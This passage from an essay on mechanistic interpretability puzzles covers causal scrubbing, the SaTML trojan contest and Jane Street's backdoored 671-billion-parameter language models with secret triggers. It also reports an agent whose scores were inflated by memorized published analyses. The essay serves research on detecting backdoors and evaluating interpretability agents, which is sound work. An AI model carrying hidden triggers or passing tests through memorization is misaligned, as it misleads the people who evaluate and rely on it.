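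Under the false explanation that only the first bit matters, b can always come from any input, which flips its value half of the time.

| Input | Output | Outputs preserved if both bits matter | Outputs preserved if only the first bit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 01 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 11 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Average | | 100% | 75% |

The false explanation still preserves 75 percent of the outputs. Even the claim that neither bit matters preserves 62.5 percent, because most outputs are 0. A score therefore has to be compared with that of a worthless explanation, which is about 50 percent for both of Casper's networks because their labels are split fairly evenly.

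Redwood Research argues that calling part of a network irrelevant means it carries no information the task needs, and that replacing its activation with zero or its average doesn't test this. Even an irrelevant part can wreck the network if its activation is set to a huge number. An activation from a random input removes the information but is still a value the network normally produces, whereas zero or the average may not be.

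### Why zero was the wrong value

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran into this problem with the image network. They set the anti-1 detectors to zero, expecting to switch them off, but the network then gave almost every picture label 1. They then worked out how much each group of detectors contributes to the logit difference. When the anti-1 group detects nothing, its contribution is negative, which pushes the network toward label 0, and setting the group to zero removed that push.

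To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the anti-1 group contributes −3 when it detects nothing and +3 when it detects an anti-1, and the rest of the network contributes +1.

| Anti-1 group | Picture from the middle band | Picture on the anti-1 side |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 − 3 = −2, label 0 | 1 + 3 = 4, label 1 |
| Set to zero | 1 + 0 = 1, label 1 | 1 + 0 = 1, label 1 |
| Set to its minimum | 1 − 3 = −2, label 0 | 1 − 3 = −2, label 0 |

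When the solvers set the group's neurons to zero, the picture that the group should detect kept its label and the other picture's label changed, which is the opposite of what removing a detector should do. The solvers then set each neuron to its minimum value over the dataset instead, which is close to its value when it detects nothing.

They divided the pictures into those nearer the "1" and those nearer the anti-1. Setting the anti-1 detectors to their minimum cut performance to 50 percent on the pictures nearer the anti-1 and had almost no effect on the others. Doing the same to the "1" detectors had the reverse effect, and removing both groups ruined performance on all the pictures. This is good evidence that each group of detectors handles a different set of pictures.

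The network was probably not guessing, although the solvers describe 50 percent as random chance. Each half of the dataset contains pictures that normally get label 1 and pictures from the middle band that get label 0. If the network gives label 0 to all of them, about half of the labels stay the same.

### Scrubbing the image network

For causal scrubbing, the solvers replaced the activations of all 200 neurons at once, using the following groups:

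| Neurons | Region of the picture being tested | Source of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 121 dead neurons | any | any picture |
| 48 "1" detectors | "1" side | a picture with a similar score |
| 48 "1" detectors | middle or anti-1 side | any picture from these two regions |
| 31 anti-1 detectors | anti-1 side | a picture with a similar score |
| 31 anti-1 detectors | middle or "1" side | any picture from these two regions |

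Between 93 and 94 percent of the network's labels stayed the same. The solvers tried tolerances from 0.01 to 10 percent for what counted as "similar", and the result fell below 93 percent only when the tolerance exceeded 1 percent. The original form of causal scrubbing permits a swap only when the two values are exactly equal. Few pictures share exactly the same score, so most active detectors would have had nothing to swap with. Redwood Research had listed this restriction among the method's limitations, and the solvers' tolerance is a sensible way around it.

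The solvers took the missing 6 percent or so as behavior that their explanation doesn't cover. Much of this gap was to be expected, because their formula already disagrees with the network on 3.8 percent of pictures. The swaps give each picture activations typical of its region, which should produce the label that the formula assigns to that region. The network's labels for most of the pictures where it disagrees with the formula should therefore change, even if the three groups of neurons are exactly right.

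The test also can't show that the network computes this particular score, because it uses the explanation only to group the pictures. Any quantity that groups them the same way, as Casper's L1 distance nearly does, would pass equally well. That is harmless here but could matter in other cases. Redwood Research warns that the method won't reveal the error if someone mistakes a detector of one feature for a detector of another that is highly correlated with it. It would have been useful to scrub the network with a different quantity, such as the total amount of ink, and see how much lower the result was.

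### The transformer, swap by swap

The solvers described the transformer as checking two filters and giving label 1 if a pair passes both. To test this, they rewrote the residual stream after attention in terms of its 128 PCA directions, which loses no information, and made swaps based on separate parts of the explanation:

- Only two directions matter, so the values along the other 126 can come from random pairs.
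- Along each of these two, only the side of the threshold matters, so a value can come from any pair on the same side.
- The filters form an AND gate, so if a pair fails one filter, its value on the other can come from any pair.

They also tried keeping three directions instead of two and ran every test on both the full network and the version with fixed attention.

| Swaps applied | Full network | Fixed attention |
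|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All but two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| All but two, plus α where β fails | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| All but two, plus β where α fails | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| All but two, plus values on the same side | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Every swap | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Removing the third direction from the full network lowers the score by 2.2 points, or about 280 labels, so the two-filter explanation leaves out something the network uses. Treating the filters as yes-or-no checks lowers the score by another 3 points, so the network uses more than which side of the threshold a filter's output falls on. After that change, the AND-gate swaps make no measurable difference. Adding only the α version gives 94.0 percent and adding only the β version gives 94.4 percent, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably random variation.

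These percentages appear to measure the share of labels that match those of the unmodified network, as the solvers define them in their summary. Elsewhere the solvers label them as accuracy against the correct labels and give 98.6 percent as the expected maximum for the full network. But keeping three directions gives 99.3 percent, and for that to be accuracy, random swaps would have had to correct at least half of the network's roughly 180 mistakes. The 92.9 percent they give as the maximum for the version with fixed attention is also that version's agreement with the full network, not its accuracy.

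So the maximum for the full network is actually 100 percent. With every swap applied, the network loses 5.9 points (about 750 labels) rather than the roughly 4 points the solvers report.

The transformer test covers less of the network than the image test. In the image test, the solvers grouped pictures by a score computed from their pixels, so the test would have exposed a score that poorly described what activates the detectors. In the transformer test, they grouped pairs by the activations themselves, which checks how the network gets from those activations to a label but not how x and y produce them. The solvers acknowledged this and noted that they could have grouped pairs by their filter values instead, but they didn't try it.

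They did check the earlier step separately, using fixed attention. Pairs with the same value on one filter lay along a straight line in the PCA plot, as predicted. But with attention fixed, a pair's position along α is just its filter value plus a constant, so only a coding error could have made this test fail. Vacuous tests like this can be easy to miss. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) applies several measures of explanation quality to systems whose correct explanations are known. One of its tests disturbs the variables an explanation leaves out, but for most of the systems there were none, so the test was vacuous.

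### Predicting a change

Causal scrubbing only checks predictions that the output will not change. A related method, the interchange intervention, also replaces values that the explanation treats as important and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For the AND gate, one could run the input 11 with the value of b taken from the input 10 and predict that the output becomes 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods within one mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one.

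Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted that a point in the transformer would change its label when it crossed one of the boundary lines they had drawn for the undisturbed network. To test this, they added random vectors of increasing length to the residual stream of the fixed-attention version, and also pushed the stream along the two boundaries. The prediction held for small shifts but quickly failed for large ones.

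They thought this was reasonable, since large shifts produce activations that don't normally occur in the network and the MLP only approximates an AND gate. It also matters little in practice, because none of the network's 12,769 possible inputs produces such activations. But it does limit the explanation, because the MLP acts like an AND gate on the activations it receives and there is no evidence that it would do so on others.

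### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. In one experiment, a program adds four digits in a particular order, and there are 24 candidate explanations, one for each possible order. Swapping caused no error when the explanation was correct, and the error grew with the number of steps the explanation got wrong.

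Other false explanations passed. In one example, the task is XOR, but the program outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The false explanation is that it outputs the second bit. This lets the test swap the first bit at random, which makes the output random. Random output is also wrong half of the time, so the average error doesn't change and the explanation gets a perfect score.

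In the other example, a program adds up a list of numbers but then mistakenly adds 2. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false explanation is that the program ignores it. Swapping the last number leaves the error at 2 half of the time. Otherwise the error becomes 0 or 4, equally often, so the average is still 2:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

Improvements on some inputs cancel the damage on others. This can happen only if the program makes mistakes to begin with, which both of Casper's networks do.

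Cancellation can't explain the scores for the two challenges, however, because the solvers counted how many of the network's own labels stayed the same after the intervention. Both false explanations above would score only 50 percent by that measure. For the transformer, this argument assumes that the percentages measure agreement with those labels.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* asked why anyone would compare average errors when they could compare the two sets of outputs directly. One reply was that someone who wants to know why a model performs well shouldn't have to explain random noise in its outputs. That is a fair reason to use averages for some purposes, but Casper had asked for an explanation of how the network works, including its mistakes.

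Even when unchanged outputs are counted, an explanation that states only that one part of a network sorts a list will pass whichever of the many sorting methods the network uses. These methods might behave differently on inputs outside the test set, so, according to the post, an explanation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

A more detailed explanation rules out more of these alternatives, but it also permits more swaps and usually scores lower. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The first and second claims together recovered 88 percent of the network's performance, the first and third recovered 84 percent, and all three recovered 72 percent. The higher scores of the vaguer explanations are not a good reason to prefer them.

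### A win or a failure for the method

Casper considered causal scrubbing the most compelling evidence in the image solution, and called the result a win for the method. He was in a good position to judge, because he knew the true labeling rule and could tell that the explanation that passed was correct. A commenter on Redwood Research's post reports that the clock explanation of modular addition also held up quite well. But these results don't show how often a false explanation would pass. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could have helped answer this by reporting scrubbing results for the ideas they discarded, but they give none.

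Goldstein raised the opposite possibility in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*. He argued that if his account of the transformer is right and the earlier one is wrong, then causal scrubbing failed, because the earlier account had passed. The reasoning is sound, but the two accounts conflict mainly over whether two attention heads pass on useful information about y. The scrubbing test began after the attention step, so it didn't address this question and would have given the same result whoever is right about the heads.

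Goldstein was still right that a high score doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct, and it isn't even clear what counts as high. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote a few months after its publication that his biggest regret was believing he knew how to interpret the numbers. Redwood Research uses a scale on which a worthless explanation gets about 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Shlegeris would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95, but he didn't know what to make of results like 20 or 50. Converting the transformer's 94.1 percent to a similar scale gives

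(94.1 − 51) / (100 − 51) ≈ 88 percent

and the image network's result becomes 86 to 88 percent. The comparison is rough, because Redwood Research measures loss and not the number of unchanged labels. Still, both explanations fall short of his informal standard, and they score about the same as each other.

Shlegeris proposed judging an explanation by what it helps researchers do, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Recovering a secret rule is another such task. The image explanation led to the rule, but the transformer explanation did not. Their scrubbing scores don't reflect this difference because they measure only how well an explanation describes the network.

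### Later evidence about such tests

Causal scrubbing is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check an explanation. The survey also reports that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior.

Few explanations of larger models would pass the full test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) based much of its validation on causal scrubbing, but its circuits didn't fully meet that standard. The researchers instead replaced activations with their averages, because even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. They argued that any unusual activations this produced should harm performance much more often than help it, which would make a circuit look worse. In a later review of causal scrubbing,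 Shlegeris wrote that the method had made explanations look bad because they really were unimpressive. He no longer expected anyone to produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, and his team had given up interpretability research, partly because of these results.

The score also depends on how many activations are swapped. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed one layer of an MNIST classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and treated the smaller network as an explanation of the original. The test replaced some activations in both networks with activations from another picture, then compared the networks' predictions. When each activation had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, the networks agreed 98.4 percent of the time. At 50 percent, agreement fell to 55.9 percent. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made all of their permitted swaps at once, so their results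 are more impressive than similar scores from a test that swaps fewer. Asiaee also gives a way to calculate the margin of error for such scores, but stresses that a precise score doesn't establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Mahale compared descriptions of the same model, they differed in 73 percent of comparisons. Using the same measure of success lowered this to 59 percent, the largest drop from any choice Mahale tested. Using the same ablation method lowered it only to 70 percent.

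Interchange interventions don't single out one explanation either. When Méloux and colleagues applied them to their small XOR network, two different algorithms scored perfectly, across a total of 159 ways of matching their steps to the network's neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one way this can happen in larger models. If two parallel pathways can each produce a behavior, a circuit that contains either pathway alone can pass.

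Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that lets them do so is enough. For people who want a single explanation, they propose stricter tests that also require a causal justification for leaving out parts of the network. By that standard, the transformer explanation would have to account for the third PCA direction, which the solvers left out even though they found in their own test that it affects about 280 labels.

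## How far watching outputs went, and later puzzles that limited it

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked inside both of Casper's networks, but they also relied on the networks' outputs and on his hints. The table shows where the decisive steps in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* came from.

| Challenge | Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Label 1 covers two separate groups of pictures | activations |
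| Image | One group resembles a "1" and the other its negative | visualizations of single neurons, computed from the weights |
| Image | The exact picture to compare with | hint |
| Image | The formula for the score | trial and error, with checks against outputs and activations |
| Image | The two cutoffs | outputs |
| Transformer | The correct label for every pair | hint |
| Transformer | Attention can stay fixed | activations, with checks against outputs |
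| Transformer | A stored vector for every x and every y | weights |
| Transformer | Two directions joined by an AND gate | activations |

Every label in the transformer challenge was already public, so the network's outputs were useful only for confirming ideas. Outputs could have been much more useful in the image challenge.

### The image rule without looking inside

Casper regretted giving the hint after someone succeeded using only the model and the reference image, without any mechanistic interpretability. Casper doesn't describe the person's method, but a short one exists. Anyone with the reference image can measure how far each MNIST picture is from it, sort the pictures by distance and color them by the network's label. Label 1 appears at both ends and label 0 in the middle, which is Casper's rule. The only real choice is how to measure distance, and adding up the pixel differences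 is one of the first things most people would try.

Still, the shortcut was easy to miss, and several other entrants got stuck. In a comment on *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, Goldstein says he had guessed that one class contained pictures slanting slightly from top left to bottom right. That isn't the rule, but he may have noticed a real tendency, because a slant changes how much of a picture's ink falls on the stroke of the "1".

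Outputs might have been enough even without the hint. By the estimates derived earlier, a picture gets label 0 if its ink off the stroke exceeds its ink on the stroke by 60.9 to 135.7 units. Suppose someone fades a label-0 picture until the difference is 61.2, just before the label changes, and then fills in one blank pixel. If that pixel lies on the hidden stroke, the difference drops to 60.2 and the label changes to 1. If it lies off the stroke, the difference rises to 62.2 and the label stays 0. Erasing an inked pixel has the opposite effect. Testing all 784 pixels this way would reveal the reference image.

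This would work on Casper's program, but his network only approximates the program. Changing a single pixel might barely affect the network's output, so a solver would probably have to change whole patches and watch the two scores instead of the label. The method is untested, but it is simple enough that we can't assume finding the rule required looking inside the network.

The image result therefore shows that people who look inside a network can recover a rule someone else has chosen, but not that they had to look inside to do so. They needed to look inside only to find the mechanism, since no list of labels could reveal that the network uses 48 detectors for the "1" and 31 for its negative.

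If questioning a model would have revealed the answer anyway, finding it by looking inside the model is weak evidence that the method works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. To measure the effect, they trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's color and horsepower. Each model follows a secret decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

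GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's decisions and guessed the rule behind them, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to new cases. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations, and in others it received the results of an interpretability tool. When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each field affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools did not reliably help.

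Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's decision beyond what the model's past decisions and explanations already reveal. If I is zero, so is the gain. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, per decision. Casper's reference image, much like a truthful explanation, left less information for the internals to add.

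### Limits on what solvers may run

Acelas tried to block such shortcuts by restricting what solvers could do with the networks. His three transformer challenges have a different restriction each.

In one puzzle, the network copies six of the twelve numbers it receives. It normally copies every other number, but Acelas trained it to copy different positions when the input has one of five secret patterns. For example, a pattern might require every number to be a multiple of 3. Each pattern covers about 10,000 inputs, and a random input has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any of them. Someone who ran a hundred million random inputs might collect hundreds of exceptions and study what they have in common, so Acelas asks solvers not to run batches of more than about a thousand. A batch of that size has less than a 1 percent chance of containing an exception.

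Another network adds binary numbers of one or two digits when its input is 9 tokens long. Solvers must predict its answers on 24-token inputs, where it does a different but related task. They may not run it on inputs longer than 9 tokens or calculate by hand what it would do on them, but they are given the numbers it uses to represent the later positions. Watching the permitted outputs can mislead solvers into assuming that the network also adds on longer inputs.

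In the remaining challenge, the solver has to repair a network that checks whether a sequence is a palindrome. Acelas has set all the weights of one attention head to zero, and the solver must choose new ones. The rules forbid gradient descent, the usual training method, because it could find working weights even if the solver didn't understand the network.

These restrictions depend on solvers' honesty, since they have the networks on their own computers. Acelas concedes that the limit on batches is hard to define precisely. He had made only preliminary attempts at the two harder challenges and thought they might be too hard to solve with existing tools. If nobody solves them, it will be hard to tell whether the methods are too weak or the puzzles are unreasonable.

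### Four secret triggers in an image network

Casper thought future challenges should not be toy problems, and his next competition used a network that classifies photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The organizers had implanted 16 trojans, which are weaknesses that make a network give a particular wrong label when a trigger is present. The triggers were small patches pasted onto a picture, visual styles such as wood grain, or ordinary objects.

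In the main contest, entrants tried to help other people find triggers. They produced ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans the organizers had already made public. A hundred contractors then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49 percent. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an image generator trained to produce patches that fool the network.

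The other contest was closer to the 2023 puzzles. Entrants had to name four secret triggers, all of them everyday objects. The rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed "any means necessary" but only one guess per trigger, and entrants had to send their code. Five entries took part:

| Trigger | Wrong label it causes | How often it works | Correct guesses out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
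| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Yun and colleagues and Angus Nicolson identified all four. Two other entries got three, and one got only the spoon.

One entrant wrongly suggested a barrel as the trigger for "drum" and boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag". A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so the method had probably found associations that any normal network would learn. Both perfect entries reduced this problem by comparing the network with a clean one. Nicolson, for instance, listed words that affected the compromised network but not a normal ImageNet network.

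That comparison may not require looking inside the networks. Someone could run both on a large collection of photographs and inspect the ones that only the compromised network labels a lawn mower. If the collection included plenty of spoons, the trigger would probably stand out. The contest showed that several methods can find hidden triggers in a fairly large network, but it had no score for an entrant who used only outputs, so we can't tell from it how much the internals helped.

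By the end of the competition, at least one method had helped people find every patch trigger and every object trigger among the public trojans, but not every style trigger. Casper and colleagues were unsure whether the methods were at fault or whether style triggers are hard for contractors to recognize.

### A network that almost always outputs 0

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle in February 2025 in which the outputs were nearly useless. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the published example, "vegetable dog". Solvers received all the weights and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. Jane Street later described how Alex, a university student, worked through the puzzle.

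Alex noticed at once that every weight was a whole number, so nobody had trained this network. Its designer had set the weights by hand to carry out a particular computation. The last layer had 48 inputs, in three blocks of 16. Alex worked out that it compared a 16-byte number v, produced by the rest of the network, with a fixed number x. For each byte it computes

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

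If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is larger by 5, it is 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, and if v is smaller, all three terms are 0. The layer adds the results for the 16 bytes and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every byte matches. The fixed number x was visible in the previous layer's constants. Alex then had to find a text that would make the rest of the network produce x.

He first treated the network as a large system of equations. He turned each ReLU into a whole-number constraint and gave the system to a solver, which ran without finishing. He then shrank the network without changing what it computed. Many neurons only passed a value along, so he merged them with their neighbors. Others could never receive a negative input, which made their ReLU irrelevant. This cut the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

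Next he calculated the range of values each neuron could take. Many could be only 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The SAT version had 200,000 variables. After a day the solver had cut these to 20,000, but it got no further.

Alex got further by reasoning that the puzzle's designer would need a function that is easy to compute but that no solver can run backward. Hash functions, which scramble a text into a fixed-length number, have this property. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical cycles, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in repeated blocks. He ran texts through the network, computed several hashes of the same texts with ordinary software, and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. The layer's values matched the hashes from MD5, an old and widely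 used hash function.

In this test, Alex chose the inputs himself, as in behavioral probing, but he read the values of an inner layer because the final output would have been 0 whatever the function was. Two unrelated 16-byte numbers match with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, so even one match was overwhelming evidence that the network computes MD5 for that text.

Alex found that the network gave the wrong MD5 hash for texts longer than 32 characters, and spent two days tracing the reason. MD5 uses the length of its input in bits, stored in separate bytes that hold at most 255 each. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which should be stored as 128 in the first byte and 1 in the second, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384 in the first byte and 0 in the second. Alex hoped this was a deliberate weakness that would let him reverse the hash, but Jane Street told him it was an accident.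 Even a network with handwritten weights may not compute what its author intended, and checking only short texts would not have revealed this error.

The final step was a brute-force search for two English words separated by a space, the format suggested by the published example. Alex had already tried a list of 10,000 words, which gives 100 million pairs, but the list was missing a word he needed. A longer list produced the answer. In principle, someone could have fed pairs of words to the network without understanding it, but knowing that the function was MD5 made the search practical, because ordinary software can compute a hash far faster than a network with millions of neurons.

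The puzzle shows that a person can identify a large program from weights and activations when outputs are almost uninformative. But Jane Street had built the network from a program, so there was certain to be one to find. The network's internals also contained exact whole numbers and perfectly repeated blocks, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Alex's success is therefore more relevant to compiled networks, such as those made with Tracr, than to Casper's transformer.

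### Puzzles with a public task

Puzzle designers can also deal with the shortcut by telling solvers everything they could learn from the outputs. The Bau Lab, a university research group, did this in its monthly puzzles. According to Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, each one is a small network trained on a known task, and the solver has to find out how the network does it. The format follows an earlier monthly series by Callum McDougall.

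Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), the April puzzle, has two transformers that find the largest number in a list. The easier one handles single digits, while the harder one receives numbers up to 99 as two separate digits and has to combine them. Both are 100 percent accurate, so their answers match those of any correct method and don't show which method they use.

For Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the May puzzle, the network reads ten letters, each from a to j, and reports how many different ones appear. It has 9,600 parameters and two layers of four attention heads. The obvious guess is that it treats all ten letters alike. One solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, presents evidence that it divides them into four groups and counts each group with a different head in the second layer:

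| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | a head attends to b if it is present and otherwise to the start marker |
| f | a head attends to f if it is present and otherwise to d, g or h |
| a, d, g, h | the first layer copies a trace of each letter to later positions, and a head reads the combined traces near the end |
| c, e, i, j | each letter weakens a head's attention to the start marker, which otherwise pushes the answer toward a low count |

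Each different letter adds about 1 to the count. For the sequence "bbacabcbaa", the network would add about 1 each for a, b and c. To test how the letters were grouped by head, the solver replaced the output of one second-layer head at a time with its average. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on sequences that contained that head's letters and stayed at 100 percent on sequences that didn't. The wrong answers were too low by about the number of different letters in the missing group.

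Nobody could have discovered this division from the outputs of a network that always counts correctly. However, the public task removes part of the difficulty Casper cared about, because a solver knows from the start to look for something that counts. The task also has no simple test of whether a solution is right. The Bau Lab asks for a clear notebook with plots, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

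*AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, also has public tasks but a stricter standard of success. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden values h:

new h = ReLU(W · h + w · x)

where x is the latest number, W is a matrix and w is a list of weights. A final matrix turns the hidden values into one score for each position.

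The smallest of these networks handles two numbers with 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's researchers derived that error rate from the weights, without running the network on examples. They also measured, in bits, how surprising the facts behind their derivation are. The signs and sizes of certain weights account for 14 bits, comparisons between pairs of coefficients for 4, and two very close matches between coefficients for 22. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and 40 bits plausibly meets that standard. An explanation that far exceeds this limit is closer to a list of coincidences.

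ARC thinks it more or less understands its 32-parameter network, but it has worked out only parts of the one with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers. Two of the larger network's 16 neurons, here called p and q, approximately follow these rules:

new p = ReLU(p + q)

new q = ReLU(x − p − q)

If the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, the pair (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum p + q is 3, 3 and 5, which is always the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on this pair. One computes the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two do the same but leave one recent number out of the maximum. This is useful for the task because leaving out the largest number makes the maximum the second-largest, while leaving out any other number changes nothing. ARC's researchers used this principle to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the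 time, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the handmade one.

Readers of the post soon made some progress. One found that the activations of four neurons are close to a weighted sum of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and a measure of how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Keane, found that the network's behavior depends on which of the two largest numbers comes first. If the largest comes first, the ReLU sets a different group of neurons to zero for each distance between the two. Once that group is known, the rest of the computation is linear and much easier to analyze. When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose from 95.3 to 100 percent, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers.

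ARC had asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from its weights, and neither reader produced one. Someone replied to Keane that such an estimate would require deducing the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of measuring them on examples. Keane's findings explain a good deal about how the network works, but they came partly from watching it run.

Unlike the other puzzles, ARC's challenge uses output testing as the baseline to beat. People can run the network on random lists and count the mistakes, and an explanation passes if its estimate is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. ARC used the same idea in a 2026 public contest, whose rules are hosted on AIcrowd. Entrants estimate the average activations of networks with random weights, which contain no planted rule or trained behavior. This is probably the cleanest way to measure the value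 of looking inside a network, since it compares the results directly with black-box testing. But a method can beat black-box testing without producing an explanation that a person could follow, so a winning method might contribute little to puzzles like Casper's.

### AI agents as solvers

ARC encouraged entrants in that contest to use language models as much as they liked. It also offered separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for ideas that improve understanding, and warned in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that the judges are less interested in opaque code optimized by a language model. Alex had used ChatGPT and Gemini to help with the MD5 puzzle, and by 2026 some solvers were giving AI agents much more of the work.

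Jane Street's next puzzle was to reassemble a network from its pieces. *I Dropped a Neural Net*, by the first person to solve it, describes 97 weight matrices that belong to 48 blocks and a final layer. Solvers had to match each block's input matrix with its output matrix and put the blocks in the right order, which leaves about 10¹²² possible arrangements. They could test each attempt on 10,000 examples but had no working network to probe. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes a solution developed with extensive use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with web search turned off so that it couldn't look up other people's solutions. The finished method runs in three and a half minutes on an inexpensive desktop computer. A person was still involved, so this doesn't show what the agent could have done alone.

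In February 2026 Jane Street set a harder test with three language models, each of which behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, each model has 671 billion parameters, and entrants could download the weights as well as query the models online. The same account lists using an automated assistant to try many different prompts among the approaches that didn't quite work. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports no success with prompts and activations, followed by partial success with methods that use the weights.

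*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the official results. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, three found the full trigger for one of the main models, and nobody completely solved the other two. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, so people could find it by chance while chatting. The trigger that three people found was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid simulation, which hardly anyone would type by accident. Behavioral probing works much better when training has made a trigger broader than intended.

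Controlled tests give a better idea of what agents do on their own. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. An agent received five examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the parts that carry out the computation. It had to explain each part and say what the whole network computes. They designed a procedure in which the agent examines a part, proposes an explanation and tests it by changing activations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent described the network's task correctly 83 percent of the time. Its explanations of single parts were weaker, averaging 0.59 out of 1.

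They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code without the procedure. It identified the task 76.7 percent of the time, as often as the same language model did with the procedure. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the activations, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. These agents took the same kind of shortcut as the person who found Casper's image rule from outside the network, and this didn't lower their score for naming the task.

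Examining the internals seemed to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the task 75 percent of the time with the full method, 57 percent without the examination stage, and 65 percent without the testing stage. However, Khan and colleagues don't report how well the models would do with the five examples alone, so the contribution of the internals can't be separated from that of the examples. Good results on small networks also didn't always carry over to a larger one. Of ten parts of a language model that adds three numbers, Claude explained eight correctly and Gemini explained one. Gemini often assumed that a part was responsible for the answer because its activity was related to it, although changing that part made little difference.

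Memorization is a further complication. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to reproduce six published analyses of language models. Its explanations looked competitive with the human experts'. But the model showed signs of having memorized at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. It also did about as well when given a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments, so the score was a poor measure of its ability to investigate. The published answers were not always reliable either. In one case, researchers had described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42 percent of 150 new examples.

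These studies tested models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Casper's original puzzles would now be a poor test for them because his program and both solutions have been online since 2023. An agent that proposes an L1 distance to a handwritten "1" may be remembering the published solution. A fair version would need a new secret rule, no reference image, and a second agent that sees only the network's outputs.

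## Whether a planted rule can be read from weights

Anyone who reruns Casper's contest with a new secret rule has to decide whether a solver should recover the labels, the program that produced them, or the computation the network carries out. The transformer's labels were public, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered only its computation.

### One set of labels, many programs

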